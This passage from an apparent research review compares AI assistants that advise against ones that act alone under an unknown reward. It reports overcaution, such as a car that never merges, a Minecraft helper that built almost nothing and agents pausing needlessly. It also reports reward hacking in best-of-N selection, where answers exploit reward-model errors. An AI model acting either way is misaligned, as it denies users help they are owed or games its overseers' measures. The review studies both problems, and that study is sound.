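In the first two conditions, the method reliably kept the robot away from the lava, and where the sensors disagreed, it went to a target that both recognised. Raw observations gave much the same result. Classifier features were much harder for both robots because, with many lava cells on a map, the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one as a target. The labels also hid much of the information the robot needed to notice something new.

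The designer in these tests was simulated, so they show only that the idea works when its assumptions hold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left studies with real designers for later. The method must also be given the setting the designer had in mind and a set of possible rewards that includes something close to the true one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a robot that receives each terrain as a mixture of red, green and blue. Probably no simple weighting of these colours would describe what Alice wants.

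### The trouble with caution

The Lavaland robot avoids lava because lava is new, so it would also avoid a giant pot of gold that Alice forgot to mention. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this and expected the key to solving it to be asking the designer further questions. Brown and colleagues describe a more serious case, a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy motorway because merging ends badly in some unlikely case.

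A worst-case system can become more cautious just by computing for longer, without learning anything about its principal. Suppose an action is better than doing nothing under 99% of the rewards the system considers possible. If the system draws 100 of these rewards at random, the action has about a 37% chance of beating doing nothing under all of them. If it has time to draw 500, the chance is below 1%. CVaR doesn't have this problem, because its score settles on a fixed value as the number of samples grows.

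A subtler problem is the choice of zero. The butter table measured every reward against the present dairy. We could measure against the farm dairy instead, by subtracting its row from the others:

| Dairy | Price | Flavour | Regular deliveries | Worst case | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | 6 | −6 | −13 | −13 | 0.5 |
| Farm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regional | −2 | −8 | 1 | −8 | −3.5 |

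Each possible owner still ranks the dairies as before, by the same margins, and the discount dairy still has the highest average. But the worst-case rule now selects the farm dairy instead of the regional one, and it would select the discount dairy if we measured against that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain that this happens because the option used as zero can't lose unless some other option beats it under every reward the system considers. The spread penalty and CVaR also depend on the zero point, because it determines which rewards count as bad and how far they spread.

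A designer who wants a cautious system must therefore choose a zero point against which to measure rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared three in an early trial. If the robot's starting position counts as zero, the robot tends to stay there when it is very unsure. The average of what the robot would meet in training worked best, probably because the test maps resembled the training maps. The third adjusted each possible reward for how much reward was available on the map overall. Brown and colleagues suggest measuring against what a human demonstrator would have earned. In their example, the demonstrator avoided the red cells of a grid, and a robot that measured against her earnings also avoided them when it was set to be cautious. For the bakery, the current dairy is a reasonable zero point while it remains available, but a poor one if it is about to close.

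Even a well-chosen zero won't help if the true reward isn't among the possibilities the assistant considers. The owner might buy butter from her sister and hate to stop, but the original table has no column for that. The regional dairy is worth 2 in every column, so the assistant would switch even under the worst-case rule.

### Pessimism in learned reward models

In recent work, the unknown reward is usually one that a program has learned. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers from a language model, and a *reward model* learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the language model to score well on the reward model, or have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score, a method called *best-of-N*. Both methods run into *reward hacking*, which here means finding answers that score well because of the reward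 model's mistakes. With best-of-N, generating more answers can make the chosen one worse, because the highest score becomes more likely to come from such a mistake.

One remedy is to lower the score of answers that the reward model is likely to misjudge. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal signals on typical answers to school mathematics problems from a collection called GSM8K. On an unusual answer, its predictions are poor, and the size of the error serves as the penalty. They then picked the best of 512 answers from a language model with three billion parameters. These are the shares of chosen answers that were correct:

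| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (other reasoning) | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The penalty helped on every test. But the system in the last column, which ignores the reward model's score and picks the most typical-looking answer, did best on the two unfamiliar tests. Even on GSM8K, adding the score gained less than one percentage point. Part of the penalty's benefit may also come from formatting. In the example that Yu and colleagues discuss, the answer with the inflated score was wrong and left out the required final line, while the answer they recovered was correct and followed the format.

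Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, build the caution into the reward model. They retrain it to give low scores to the answers that best-of-N would pick, while still predicting people's recorded preferences. They measure those scores against a reference policy that imitates the original data, which fixes the zero point. In a test on summarising online posts, a language model's best-of-N summaries beat human ones 39.2% of the time with the pessimistic reward model, up from 32.0% with the ordinary one. Xu and colleagues warn that too much pessimism makes a system reject good policies along with overrated ones.

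Another approach is to train several reward models and treat their disagreement as uncertainty. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that this can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model overrates long answers by the same amount. Their scores would be the same if long answers really were that much better, so no calculation on the scores alone can distinguish the two cases. As in the example of the owner's sister, every reward the system considers is wrong in the same way.

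Averaging the models removes only the errors they don't share. If each of J models has error variance σ² and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, then the variance of the averaged error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

At a correlation of 0.5, using five models reduces the variance to 60% of that of a single model, and adding more models can never reduce it below 50%.

Afrin and Shihab also compared several ways of combining five reward models, using 120 mathematics problems with 32 candidate answers each. Taking the lowest score led to a correct answer on 10.8% of the problems, as did subtracting a penalty for disagreement. The plain average led to a correct answer on 10.0%, one problem fewer. Using five models beat using one by about three percentage points. The test was small and the language model rarely produced a correct answer, so the test could have missed a modest benefit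 from caution.

Caution early in training may not carry over to later stages either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) found more reward hacking in language models that had first learned to stay closer to their original behaviour. However, the study compared only three settings, and its measure of hacking was erratic.

On this evidence, a penalty is useful when a system searches through many options and can tell which ones the reward model is likely to misjudge. Disagreement among similar models is a weak guide to which options those are. Hahami and colleagues give the same condition for their formula, which works only if the stated uncertainty matches the reward model's actual error.

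### The principal's own attitude to risk

So far the risk has come from not knowing what the owner wants. But an action can also be risky when her wishes are clear. Even if the assistant knows that she wants cheap butter above all, it may not know whether the price will rise or fall next month. How much of that risk to take depends partly on her own taste.

*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of Nate and Kate, who are each planning a dinner. Both think restaurant A is more than twice as good as restaurant B, and that they have about a 50% chance of getting a table at A and are certain to get one at B. Nate tries A, while Kate books B because she would rather be safe. An assistant that knew only their ratings and the odds could not tell which restaurant each of them would want it to choose.

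The system therefore also has to be uncertain about its user's attitude to risk. Suppose restaurant A is worth 10, B is worth 4 and no dinner is worth 0. Trying A has an average value of 5 and a standard deviation of 5. Nate goes by the average, so he values the attempt at 5. Kate subtracts half the standard deviation, so she values it at 2.5. If the assistant thinks its user is equally likely to be like either of them, and their scores are on the same scale, trying A is worth 3.75 on average and B is worth 4, so the assistant should book B. It should try A only if it puts the chance of a user like Kate below 40%.

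This assistant is risk-neutral about its own uncertainty, since it averages over the two possible users. It is cautious about the table because the user might be Kate. If its designers had instead told it to mark down every uncertain outcome, it would send Nate to the worse restaurant even after learning that he likes taking risks. Brown and colleagues also separate uncertainty about what a person wants from that person's attitude to risk. Their method guards against misreading what a demonstrator wants, whereas some earlier methods try to copy how much risk the demonstrator takes.

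Many principals are probably more like Kate. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite decades of experiments in which most people avoid risk in most situations, including in a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. But most also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. In both cases, choosing the gamble on $5 million means giving up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. No assignment of values to the sums of money makes both preferences maximise the average value. So a system that represents its principal only by a reward to be averaged can misjudge her preferences between gambles, even if it values every outcome correctly.

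If the owner dislikes risky outcomes, an assistant that acts for her should avoid them too. This gives designers a better reason to make automation cautious than the lack of a veto does. An adviser that tells her the odds has less need to know her attitude to risk, because she applies it herself when she decides whether to accept a proposal.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe two ways to settle how much risk a system that acts alone should take. As a *proxy agent*, it would copy its user's attitude to risk, as a personal assistant might. As an *off-the-shelf tool*, it would have an attitude that its developer sets or tightly limits, which matters when a reckless user could hurt other people. A proxy agent is harder to build because it has to learn the user's attitude. It could offer the user hypothetical bets, but Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that people's choices in such bets don't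 predict what they do when the stakes are real.

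## What happened when advice and automation were compared?

De Peuter and Kaski tested an adviser, a hybrid and several automating systems on two tasks, planning a day trip and deciding how much stock to produce. A computer program simulated the principal, who knew how to solve such problems in general but had never seen the particular one she faced. She also couldn't put her goal into words, so the assistant had to work it out during its only attempt at helping her.

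### How the adviser predicts a response

The assistant starts out uncertain about the reward parameters, ω, which describe what the principal wants, and the bias parameters, θ, which describe how her decisions depart from what would serve her best. An adviser needs both to interpret a refusal. A tourist who turns down a museum may dislike museums, or she may dislike changing a plan she has already made. If the adviser mistakes her reluctance to change plans for a dislike of museums, it may stop suggesting museums to someone who would love them.

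The adviser acts by making suggestions. After each response from the principal, the adviser updates its beliefs about ω and θ together by Bayes' rule, which requires a model of how she responds to advice.

In the model that De Peuter and Kaski propose, she first thinks of an action herself. Let Q(a) be the total future reward she expects from taking action a now. She settles on a with a probability proportional to

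p(a) · exp(β₁ · Q(a)),

where p(a) is her initial leaning towards the action and β₁ measures how reliably she finds good ones. She then considers the recommendation a′, and switches to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β₂ · [Q(a′) − Q(a)])).

This is the curve that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for a noisy principal, except that the principal now compares the proposal with her own idea instead of with leaving things as they are. A higher β₂ means a more reliable comparison. Where doing nothing is possible, she then compares her choice with that too. Her biases enter through Q, which she calculates from her own picture of the problem, and that picture may be wrong.

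In the day-trip task, β₂ was always ten times β₁. With β₁ at 2 and β₂ at 20, she switches to advice that looks 0.1 better than her own idea 88% of the time, and to advice that looks 0.1 worse 12% of the time. But when she comes up with ideas herself, she is only 22% more likely to choose an option than one that is 0.1 worse. De Peuter and Kaski reason that comparing two options is easier than searching through all of them. That is plausible, but the tenfold ratio also favours advice, because advice is most useful to someone who recognises good options but seldom finds them.

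### Choosing advice by simulation

To choose a suggestion, the assistant simulates many possible exchanges. For each one, it draws a combination of ω and θ from its current beliefs, which represents one possible principal. It picks a suggestion, usually one that has scored well so far but sometimes one it has rarely tried. It then simulates her response and the resulting state, and continues for a few steps. It adds up the rewards using that principal's reward function and updates the average score of the first suggestion. In the day-trip task, the assistant ran 750,000 of these simulations, each looking up to two suggestions ahead, before giving the suggestion with the highest average score.

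This is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*. The simulated exchanges form a tree, with a branch for each suggestion and each response to it. The branch that follows a refusal contains mostly principals who tend to refuse, so the search there accounts for what a refusal would reveal. The assistant can therefore value a suggestion partly for what it would learn from the answer, which is nothing if every possible principal would respond the same way.

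The hybrid uses the same search, but its options also include changing the plan directly.

### Planning a day trip

The principal had to plan a day of at most about 12 hours, choosing from 100 sights. Each sight had a location, an admission price and a visiting time, and covered some of 20 topics, which might include art or history. A trip scored well if she spent much of the day at sights that matched her interests and the total price was acceptable to her. About half of the simulated principals had an *anchoring bias*, which made them refuse to consider any sight more than 500 metres from their current route.

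De Peuter and Kaski ran the task 75 times, with new sights and a new principal each time. In each run, every method helped the same principal. They compared the adviser and the hybrid with a principal who had no help and with three kinds of automation:

- The first watched her plan alone for a while, then started again and planned the trip itself.
- The second asked her to compare pairs of trips and then planned.
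- The third, *partial automation*, acted by default but could hand her control for a single step, without giving advice.

They measured the quality of the trip against the number of interactions, counting each action she took and each question she answered as one.

The adviser did significantly better than all of these from 18 interactions onward, and the hybrid did so from 8. The adviser started slowly because the trip began empty and only the principal could add to it. After five interactions the trip could have at most five sights, while an automating system could already have filled the day.

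The hybrid could also get around the anchoring bias by adding a distant sight itself. When De Peuter and Kaski ran 50 trips with unbiased principals, the adviser pulled ahead after 9 interactions and the hybrid had no significant advantage over it. So part of the hybrid's lead in the main experiment came from making changes that the principal would have refused. These changes helped the simulated principal because her reward function valued staying near the route only for the walking time it saved. A real tourist who keeps refusing distant sights might prefer to stay in one neighbourhood. De Peuter and Kaski cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that observing a person's behaviour is not always enough to separate her biases from her reward.

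Here the adviser could identify who had the anchoring bias with 95% accuracy after two interactions. Versions of the adviser that assumed everyone had the bias, or that nobody did, produced significantly worse trips after 11 interactions. The bias made no difference before then, probably because the adviser was suggesting attractive sights close to the route anyway.

### Stocking a bakery

In the second task, a business owner decided at each of 50 steps how much of three products to make, up to 12 items in total. Demand varied, unsold goods cost money to store, and running out meant losing future business. De Peuter and Kaski give the example of a bakery that sells out of croissants and loses customers to a competitor. The assistant knew how demand varied but not the profits and costs. The owner knew those, but planned with a single guess at demand that was often too high or too low.

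These are the average rewards over 20 runs, with later steps counting for slightly less:

| Method | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Automation that knew the true reward | 187.6 |
| Adviser | 185.5 |
| Hybrid | 175.0 |
| Watching for 10 steps, then automating | 165.6 |
| Partial automation | 163.1 |
| Owner alone | 123.7 |

The adviser came within about 1% of a system that knew exactly what the owner wanted, and it significantly outperformed every method that didn't know this. The significance test compared the methods run by run, since each worked with the same owners and the same demand. The averages have standard errors of roughly 8 to 12, so the gaps may look like chance without that pairing.

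The order changed when the owner had few interactions with the assistant. The best method was then to automate from the prior, which means running the bakery on the assistant's initial beliefs about what owners want, without consulting this one. This result is partly due to the measure, since an adviser can't run the bakery on days when the owner makes no decision. With ten interactions, an adviser gets ten days of trading, while an automating system gets all fifty. The hybrid was best from 19 interactions until the fiftieth, when the adviser overtook it.

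The initial beliefs were also quite good. Partial automation could have handed control back to the owner, but in this task it never did, so its score of 163.1 is what the assistant could earn without learning anything about her. The adviser earned 22.4 more, but the owner had to make 50 decisions, so the gain was about 0.45 per decision. For comparison, the most profitable product earned 1 per item. If the time and effort of making a decision are worth more to her than that 0.45 gain, she should let the assistant run the bakery.

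The hybrid's score is puzzling because the hybrid could have given advice at every step. With accurate beliefs and a perfect search, it would have done at least as well as the adviser on average. Presumably it sometimes acted on a mistaken belief that the owner would have caught if it had given advice instead. De Peuter and Kaski conclude that combining advice with automation outperforms advice alone, but in the bakery task this is true only while the owner's interactions are limited.

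### Why the adviser did better

The adviser's estimates of the principal's reward were slightly more accurate in the day-trip task, but De Peuter and Kaski consider the difference too small to explain its lead. They also compared the methods by the number of changes made to the trip, and let the automating system start with everything it had learned from 30 interactions. The automating system improved the trip faster at first, but the adviser overtook it after about 10 changes, despite starting with no observations.

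They attribute more of the lead to how mistakes are handled. A bad suggestion usually has no effect because the principal ignores it, while a bad direct change goes into the plan. Mistakes were common. The assistant represented its beliefs by 1,024 possible principals, drawn at the start and never replaced. The real principal could like or not like each of 20 topics, which allows more than a million patterns of interest, so her true pattern was almost certainly missing. As the trip progressed, every method became confident in estimates that were still wrong. A penalty for uncertainty would hardly have restrained an automating system by then, because it would have had no uncertainty left to penalize.

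The principal's responses to advice fit this explanation. The principal accepted a growing share of suggestions over the first five interactions, as the adviser's estimates improved. That share fell after ten interactions, but by then few of the remaining sights would have improved the trip, and acceptance of random suggestions fell too.

Still, the experiments don't isolate the effect of the principal's veto. An advised principal refuses bad suggestions and also contributes her own ideas at every step, and an automating system gets neither kind of help. De Peuter and Kaski did not run a direct test, which would keep the adviser's beliefs and search the same but make the principal follow every suggestion.

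The adviser also had an accurate model of the principal. The simulated principals followed the same two-step rule that the assistant used to predict them, and only the rule's numbers were unknown. Getting one of those numbers wrong had a limited effect. In the bakery task, advisers that assumed a fixed bias for every owner scored between 173.3 and 179.9, below 185.5 but above every automating system that had to learn the reward. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the rule itself is wrong, and they doubt that anyone could build a perfect model of a human.

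The simulations also didn't account for the effort of reading suggestions. In both tasks, the principal couldn't interrupt the hybrid when it acted directly, so the hybrid lacked the adviser's main safeguard. The automating systems maximised average reward, so the study didn't test whether the greater risk-aversion that De Peuter and Kaski expect of automation would have helped.

### Proposals that are hard to judge

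A programmer may reject a large rewrite of her code because checking it would take all afternoon, even if the rewrite is good. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, added this problem to a model of advice. In their version, the principal accepts a proposal with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−κ · [gain − ρ · g(d)])),

where d is the distance between the proposal and the present state, g turns that distance into a difficulty, and ρ is how strongly difficulty puts her off. κ measures how decisively she responds.

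In one of their examples, κ is 1, ρ is 0.5, a proposal's gain equals its distance, and its difficulty is the distance squared. She accepts about 62% of proposals at distance 1, 50% at distance 2, and only 18% at distance 3, although those would gain her the most. Her answer to a proposal at about distance 3 also reveals the most about ρ. Zhu and colleagues proved that, under fairly general conditions, the proposals that reveal the most about ρ are ones she will probably refuse. An adviser that only tries to get its next proposal accepted will therefore learn slowly what she can judge.

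They tested this on a map with a short shared path that split into four branches. The simulated user wanted to reach the end of one branch, and the adviser had five proposals to get her there without knowing which. These are the success rates over 200 runs with a user who found distant proposals hard to judge:

| Adviser | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Always proposes the state with the highest expected value | 0% |
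| Considers only her next response, using typical users' difficulty | 20% |
| Considers only her next response, learning her own difficulty | 21.5% |
| Looks two proposals ahead, learning from each response | 51.5% |
| Looks two proposals ahead, knowing the user | 99% |

When proposals were easier to judge, looking ahead gave no advantage.

The case for bold advice is limited because the user refused distant proposals even when they were what she wanted, and each refusal used up one of five proposals. A system that acts alone avoids this problem because nobody has to judge its plan before it takes effect. Zhu and colleagues didn't include such a system, so their results don't show whether the problem is large enough to make automation the better choice.

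### Building without a blueprint

The Minecraft assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues trained shows how much an automating system can do without knowing the goal. Each correct change to the house earned 1 point and each wrong one lost 1. A system that acts alone should therefore place a block only if it is more than 50% sure that the block belongs there, leaving aside anything it might learn from the player's reaction. An adviser could propose a block it was only 10% sure of, if the player lost nothing by refusing.

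PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, failed to train a useful assistant. Early in training, most of the assistant's changes were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. The first version contributed 0% of the house, and the best of several improved versions contributed about 7%. Nobody had told the assistant to avoid risk, but its behavior looked like extreme caution. Laidlaw and colleagues think the feedback was too noisy for PPO to learn to guess the goal and act on its guesses at the same time. AssistanceZero separates these tasks by using a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next moves, and a tree search to choose an action based on those predictions.

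Another assistant worked like autocomplete in a code editor, acting only when it was very sure what the player would do next. It saved a simulated player about 5 of her 245 building actions, while AssistanceZero saved about 65. The autocomplete-style assistant was nearly useless because it held back whenever it was unsure, even though mistakes in the game were easy to undo.

The accuracy of the simulated player mattered too. Laidlaw and colleagues trained assistants with eight different models of the player and tested each assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with players who pursued their goal almost perfectly did worst, and those trained with models that combined planning with imitation of real people did best. De Peuter and Kaski's experiments left open whether the form of the model makes a difference, but in this game it did.

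In the final test, 16 people each built the same house five times, first for practice and then in four conditions in varying order: alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human expert, and with a human expert. They didn't know which helper they had. They rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the expert's at 4.0. None of the helpers was limited to making suggestions, so the study is evidence that automation can help when the goal is hidden, but not that it helps more than advice.

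### Tests with real users

*Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (Khurana, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared two assistants that 20 people used in Google Sheets and the design program Figma. One tried to carry out the whole task from a typed request. The other gave illustrated instructions and offered to automate the routine steps, letting users correct the details first.

| | Full automation | Guidance with optional automation |
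|---|---|---|
| People who finished the Sheets tasks | 0 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| People who finished the Figma tasks | 0 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Average share of the Sheets tasks completed | 35% | 88.5% |
| Average share of the Figma tasks completed | 20% | 55% |
| Trial-and-error attempts | 192 | 89 |

About three quarters of the attempts with full automation involved undoing something the automation had done wrong, compared with 15% of the attempts with guidance. Even so, six people preferred full automation, most of them men who worked in computer science and wanted to save time.

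This comparison provides little evidence about hidden rewards, because the researchers set the tasks and the goals were known. The automating assistant failed mostly because it was weak. It chose from a set of ready-made functions and often made mistakes when a request needed several at once. Khurana and colleagues deliberately accepted such errors to reflect how real products behaved. A stronger assistant would leave less to undo, which might make the gap between advice and automation much smaller.

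The user's own preferences mattered more in a study with people who are blind or have low vision. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first recorded four people using a web agent for a week. In 13% of the requests the agent could carry out, several options fitted equally well and it picked one. One participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, and the agent chose among equally priced bottles without mentioning that they came in different flavours.

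Morae is a hybrid designed to prevent this. At each step, it checks whether the request leaves a choice open, and if so it stops and presents the options. Ten other participants used it for shopping, calendar and document tasks, and compared it with TaxyAI, the open-source agent Morae builds on, and OpenAI's Operator, both of which made most choices themselves.

| Agent | Choices that matched the user's preferences | Tasks completed | Average time |
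|---|---|---|---|
| TaxyAI | 1.92 | 2.60 | 56 seconds |
| Operator | 2.98 | 3.90 | 87 seconds |
| Morae | 4.03 | 5.50 | 129 seconds |

Morae took about 50% longer than Operator, but its users made about a third more choices that matched their preferences. All ten participants preferred Morae. Some of its advantage came from accessibility, because it described each action aloud, while Operator showed its work as a stream of images that a screen reader can't read. One participant said they would be comfortable letting the agent continue on its own, and suggested letting users set how often it pauses.

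A hybrid like this can protect a preference only if it detects that there is a choice to make. When it misses one, it acts as an automating system without the user knowing. In a separate test on 256 tasks, Morae made about 70% of the pauses it should have, and about 40% of its pauses were unnecessary or too early. It succeeded on 65.6% of the tasks that required a pause, compared with 50.8% for Operator. Operator did better on tasks where the user had nothing to decide, succeeding on 55.5% compared with Morae's 44.8%. Morae ran on GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and a newer model might detect choices more reliably.

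## Can errors about the reward be corrected, and by whom?

If the bakery's assistant is wrong about what the owner wants, either of them can correct the error at several points. The owner can refuse a contract before anyone signs it, which spares her the bad flour altogether. Once the contract is running, she can cancel it and send back the flour, but she pays a fee and bears any harm the flour has already done. The assistant can also learn from the episode and choose better next time, which helps her only if there is another contract. Sometimes one act both undoes part of a mistake and teaches the assistant, as when the player in the building game broke a surplus block and the assistant removed the rest.

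### Why thinking longer doesn't help

An assistant can't discover that it is wrong about the owner by thinking harder, because its estimate that the cheap mill is worth +1 already accounts for everything it knows about her. If the same facts supported a lower figure, the estimate should have been lower from the start.

The uneven loaves illustrate this. When the owner threw them out, the assistant's estimate of the cheap mill's value fell from +1 to −2. If she had sold them, it would have risen to +4. Before she did either, the assistant considered the two equally likely, so its estimate was the average of −2 and +4, which is +1. It had no reason to raise or lower that estimate until it saw what she did.

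Real systems take shortcuts, so more computing time can bring an estimate closer to what the evidence supports. The day-trip assistant, for instance, could have considered more than 1,024 possible principals. But it could not have learned whether this tourist liked museums without new evidence, such as a refusal, an answer to a question or her reaction to an outcome. The outcome alone is often not enough. The bakery's assistant can infer from falling bread sales that the flour is bad, but not how much the owner minds.

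Some responses carry no information either, such as the owner's signature for the steady mill, which she would give in any case. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* proves a related limit for a robot that assumes a person simply does what is best for her at that moment. If her action would also have been best under a rival goal, seeing it can't make the robot certain of the true goal, however reliable she is. Suppose the robot starts from even odds between the two goals, and the action is the only best one under the true goal but ties with one other action under the rival. Seeing the action once then raises the robot's belief in the true goal to two thirds at most.

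### What an undo button is worth

Suppose the assistant acts first, and the owner then finds out what the action is worth to her. She can reverse it at a loss of *k*, which covers the cancellation fee and any harm so far. She will do so whenever U, the value of leaving the action in place, is below −*k*. Acting is therefore worth E[max(U, −*k*)], and for a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ,

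E[max(U, −*k*)] = −*k* + (μ + *k*) · Φ((μ + *k*)/σ) + σ · φ((μ + *k*)/σ).

Here are the values for the action with mean −1 and standard deviation 2, which an adviser should propose and an automating system should normally leave alone:

| Loss from undoing, *k* | Value of acting |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 1 | −0.20 |
| 2 | −0.60 |
| 4 | −0.94 |
| No way to undo | −1 |

If undoing an action loses nothing, acting is worth exactly as much as proposing, because cancelling the action has the same effect as refusing the proposal. Acting stops being worthwhile when *k* reaches about 0.62. If the action cannot be undone, acting is worth the plain average.

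An automating system should also choose differently when the owner loses little by undoing its actions. Option B, with mean 0 and standard deviation 4, was the better one to propose, but option A, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5, was the better one to act on. If undoing either one would set the owner back less than about 1.4, the system should act on B. The contrast that De Peuter and Kaski draw between advising and automating therefore largely disappears where she loses little by reversing bad decisions, and an automating system can take almost as many long shots as an advising one.

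Letting the owner undo an action can work better than letting her refuse a proposal, because by then she has tasted the bread. Suppose she misjudges one written proposal in five but always judges the bread correctly. Proposing the action with mean −1 is then worth about 0.04, while taking it with an undo at *k* = 0.5 is worth 0.07, so a short trial order of flour may serve her better than a careful description of it.

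All of this assumes that she notices the harm. If she overlooks some bad actions, regardless of their size, she has to catch at least 72% of all bad actions for acting to be worthwhile, even when undoing is free. At *k* = 0.5, she has to catch 93%. Her inattention is also more dangerous when the assistant acts than when it advises. If she never opens the assistant's letters, a proposal has no effect, but a contract the assistant has already signed stays in force.

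She also has to notice in time. If each day of bad flour adds 0.1 to the loss from undoing, acting is worthwhile only if she reliably reacts within six days. The loss may grow faster once other decisions depend on the contract, for example if she changes her recipes to suit the new flour. Some harms can't be reversed. If the flour contains traces of nuts and a customer with an allergy eats the bread, cancelling the contract won't help that customer.

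### Learning when mistakes are permanent

A system that learns by trial and error needs to be able to recover from its errors. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. The system can find out which is which only by trying one, and if it chooses wrong, it can't go back. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that every mistake is recoverable.

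One solution is a *mentor*, which in this research means a person, or a policy already known to be safe, that can choose the action when the system asks.

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an idealised system of this kind. It assigns a probability to each of many models of the world. At every step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, say 95%, and plans for the worst of them. To decide whether to ask a mentor, it randomly draws one model of the world and one model of the mentor according to their probabilities. It hands over control if the mentor's way of acting looks better than its own cautious plan by more than a random margin, or if that plan has an estimated value of zero.

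Cohen and Hutter prove that the system eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove that if some event has never happened, a system with β close enough to 1 will probably never be the one to cause it. The event must be simple enough for the system's models to detect, but nobody has to list it in advance or know that it is bad.

The proof uses the fact that, for every such event, the system's models include a copy of the true world in which all rewards drop to zero as soon as the event occurs. Past experience can't provide evidence against this copy, because the event has never occurred. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the system plans for, so causing the event always looks worthless in the worst case.

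The required β depends on the prior probabilities. The chance that the guarantee fails is at most (1 − β)/(c · w), where w is the prior probability of the true world and c is the probability of the copy relative to it. If both are 0.01, β must be at least 0.999999 to keep this bound at or below 1%. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor make all the decisions at first, which should raise the probability of the true world before the system takes over.

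This guarantee requires less of the person than a veto does. To refuse a dangerous plan, she has to recognise the danger, and Cohen and Hutter point out that a mentor may fail to do so even if she would never cause the same disaster herself. Their guarantee requires only that she not cause the disaster when she is in charge. The system can also improve on her choices rather than simply imitate them. In one of their examples, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of ½, and the system learns to choose the larger reward more than half the time.

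This approach makes the strong assumption that the system's models include both the true world and the mentor's true policy. Its guarantees on performance and asking hold only in the long run, and the calculation is feasible only for very simple sets of models. The system also observes its rewards, so it is uncertain about the world rather than about what the principal wants. If those rewards are not the ones the principal cares about, the system should still avoid unprecedented disasters, but it could keep doing familiar things that the principal dislikes. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) extends the idea and bounds how far the system falls behind the best of several mentors. It also leaves to later work the task of developing a version that a computer could run.

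*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) starts from a setting closer to an unknown reward. In each round the system sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what she would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the system never observes. It aims to maximise the product of these probabilities over all rounds, which is the chance of getting through without any catastrophe. Small risks add up quickly. If every action has a 99.9% chance of being safe, the system has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and almost no chance of surviving 10,000.

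Their first result is that, in the worst case, a system that asks the mentor in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor never would. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into so many sections that the system can't ask about most of them. Knowing what is safe in one section doesn't help the system in the next, so it has to guess, and its mistakes accumulate.

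The positive result needs two more assumptions. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn if mistakes are harmless, and what she does in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one. Plaut and colleagues call this second condition *local generalization*. For example, a doctor's decision about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray is probably right for a 3.1 mm spot too. The system follows what it has learned of the mentor's policy, but asks her whenever the present situation is too different from any in which she took the action it is considering. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which it asks and its *regret* both go to zero. Regret here is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and the system's.

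The 2025 paper extends this to Markov decision processes where the system must also earn reward, some actions are irreversible, and there are no restarts. It compares the system with a mentor who starts in the same state and then chooses her own actions, so a system that falls into Hell does badly by this measure even if it then acts as well as it can there. Plaut and colleagues prove that the system's average loss per step relative to the mentor and the rate at which it asks both go to zero.

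These systems learn from what the mentor does and do not need to know the reward, so the approach is attractive when nobody can write the reward down. The bakery's assistant would sign contracts like those it has seen the owner sign and bring her the unfamiliar ones. But the guarantee depends on how good the owner's own decisions are. A mentor also has to know what to do, whereas a principal with a veto only has to judge whether a proposal is better than her own idea.

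In practice the system might ask very often. The bound on the number of questions over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of features that describe a situation. Leaving out constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody knows how to build one.

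Without a mentor, a cautious system can at least decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies a system that may abstain in any situation and starts with a policy that works in familiar ones. It can learn to act in more situations by trying things close to what it knows. But if every situation is far from anything familiar, it has no safe way to begin.

### When the mistake is in the model

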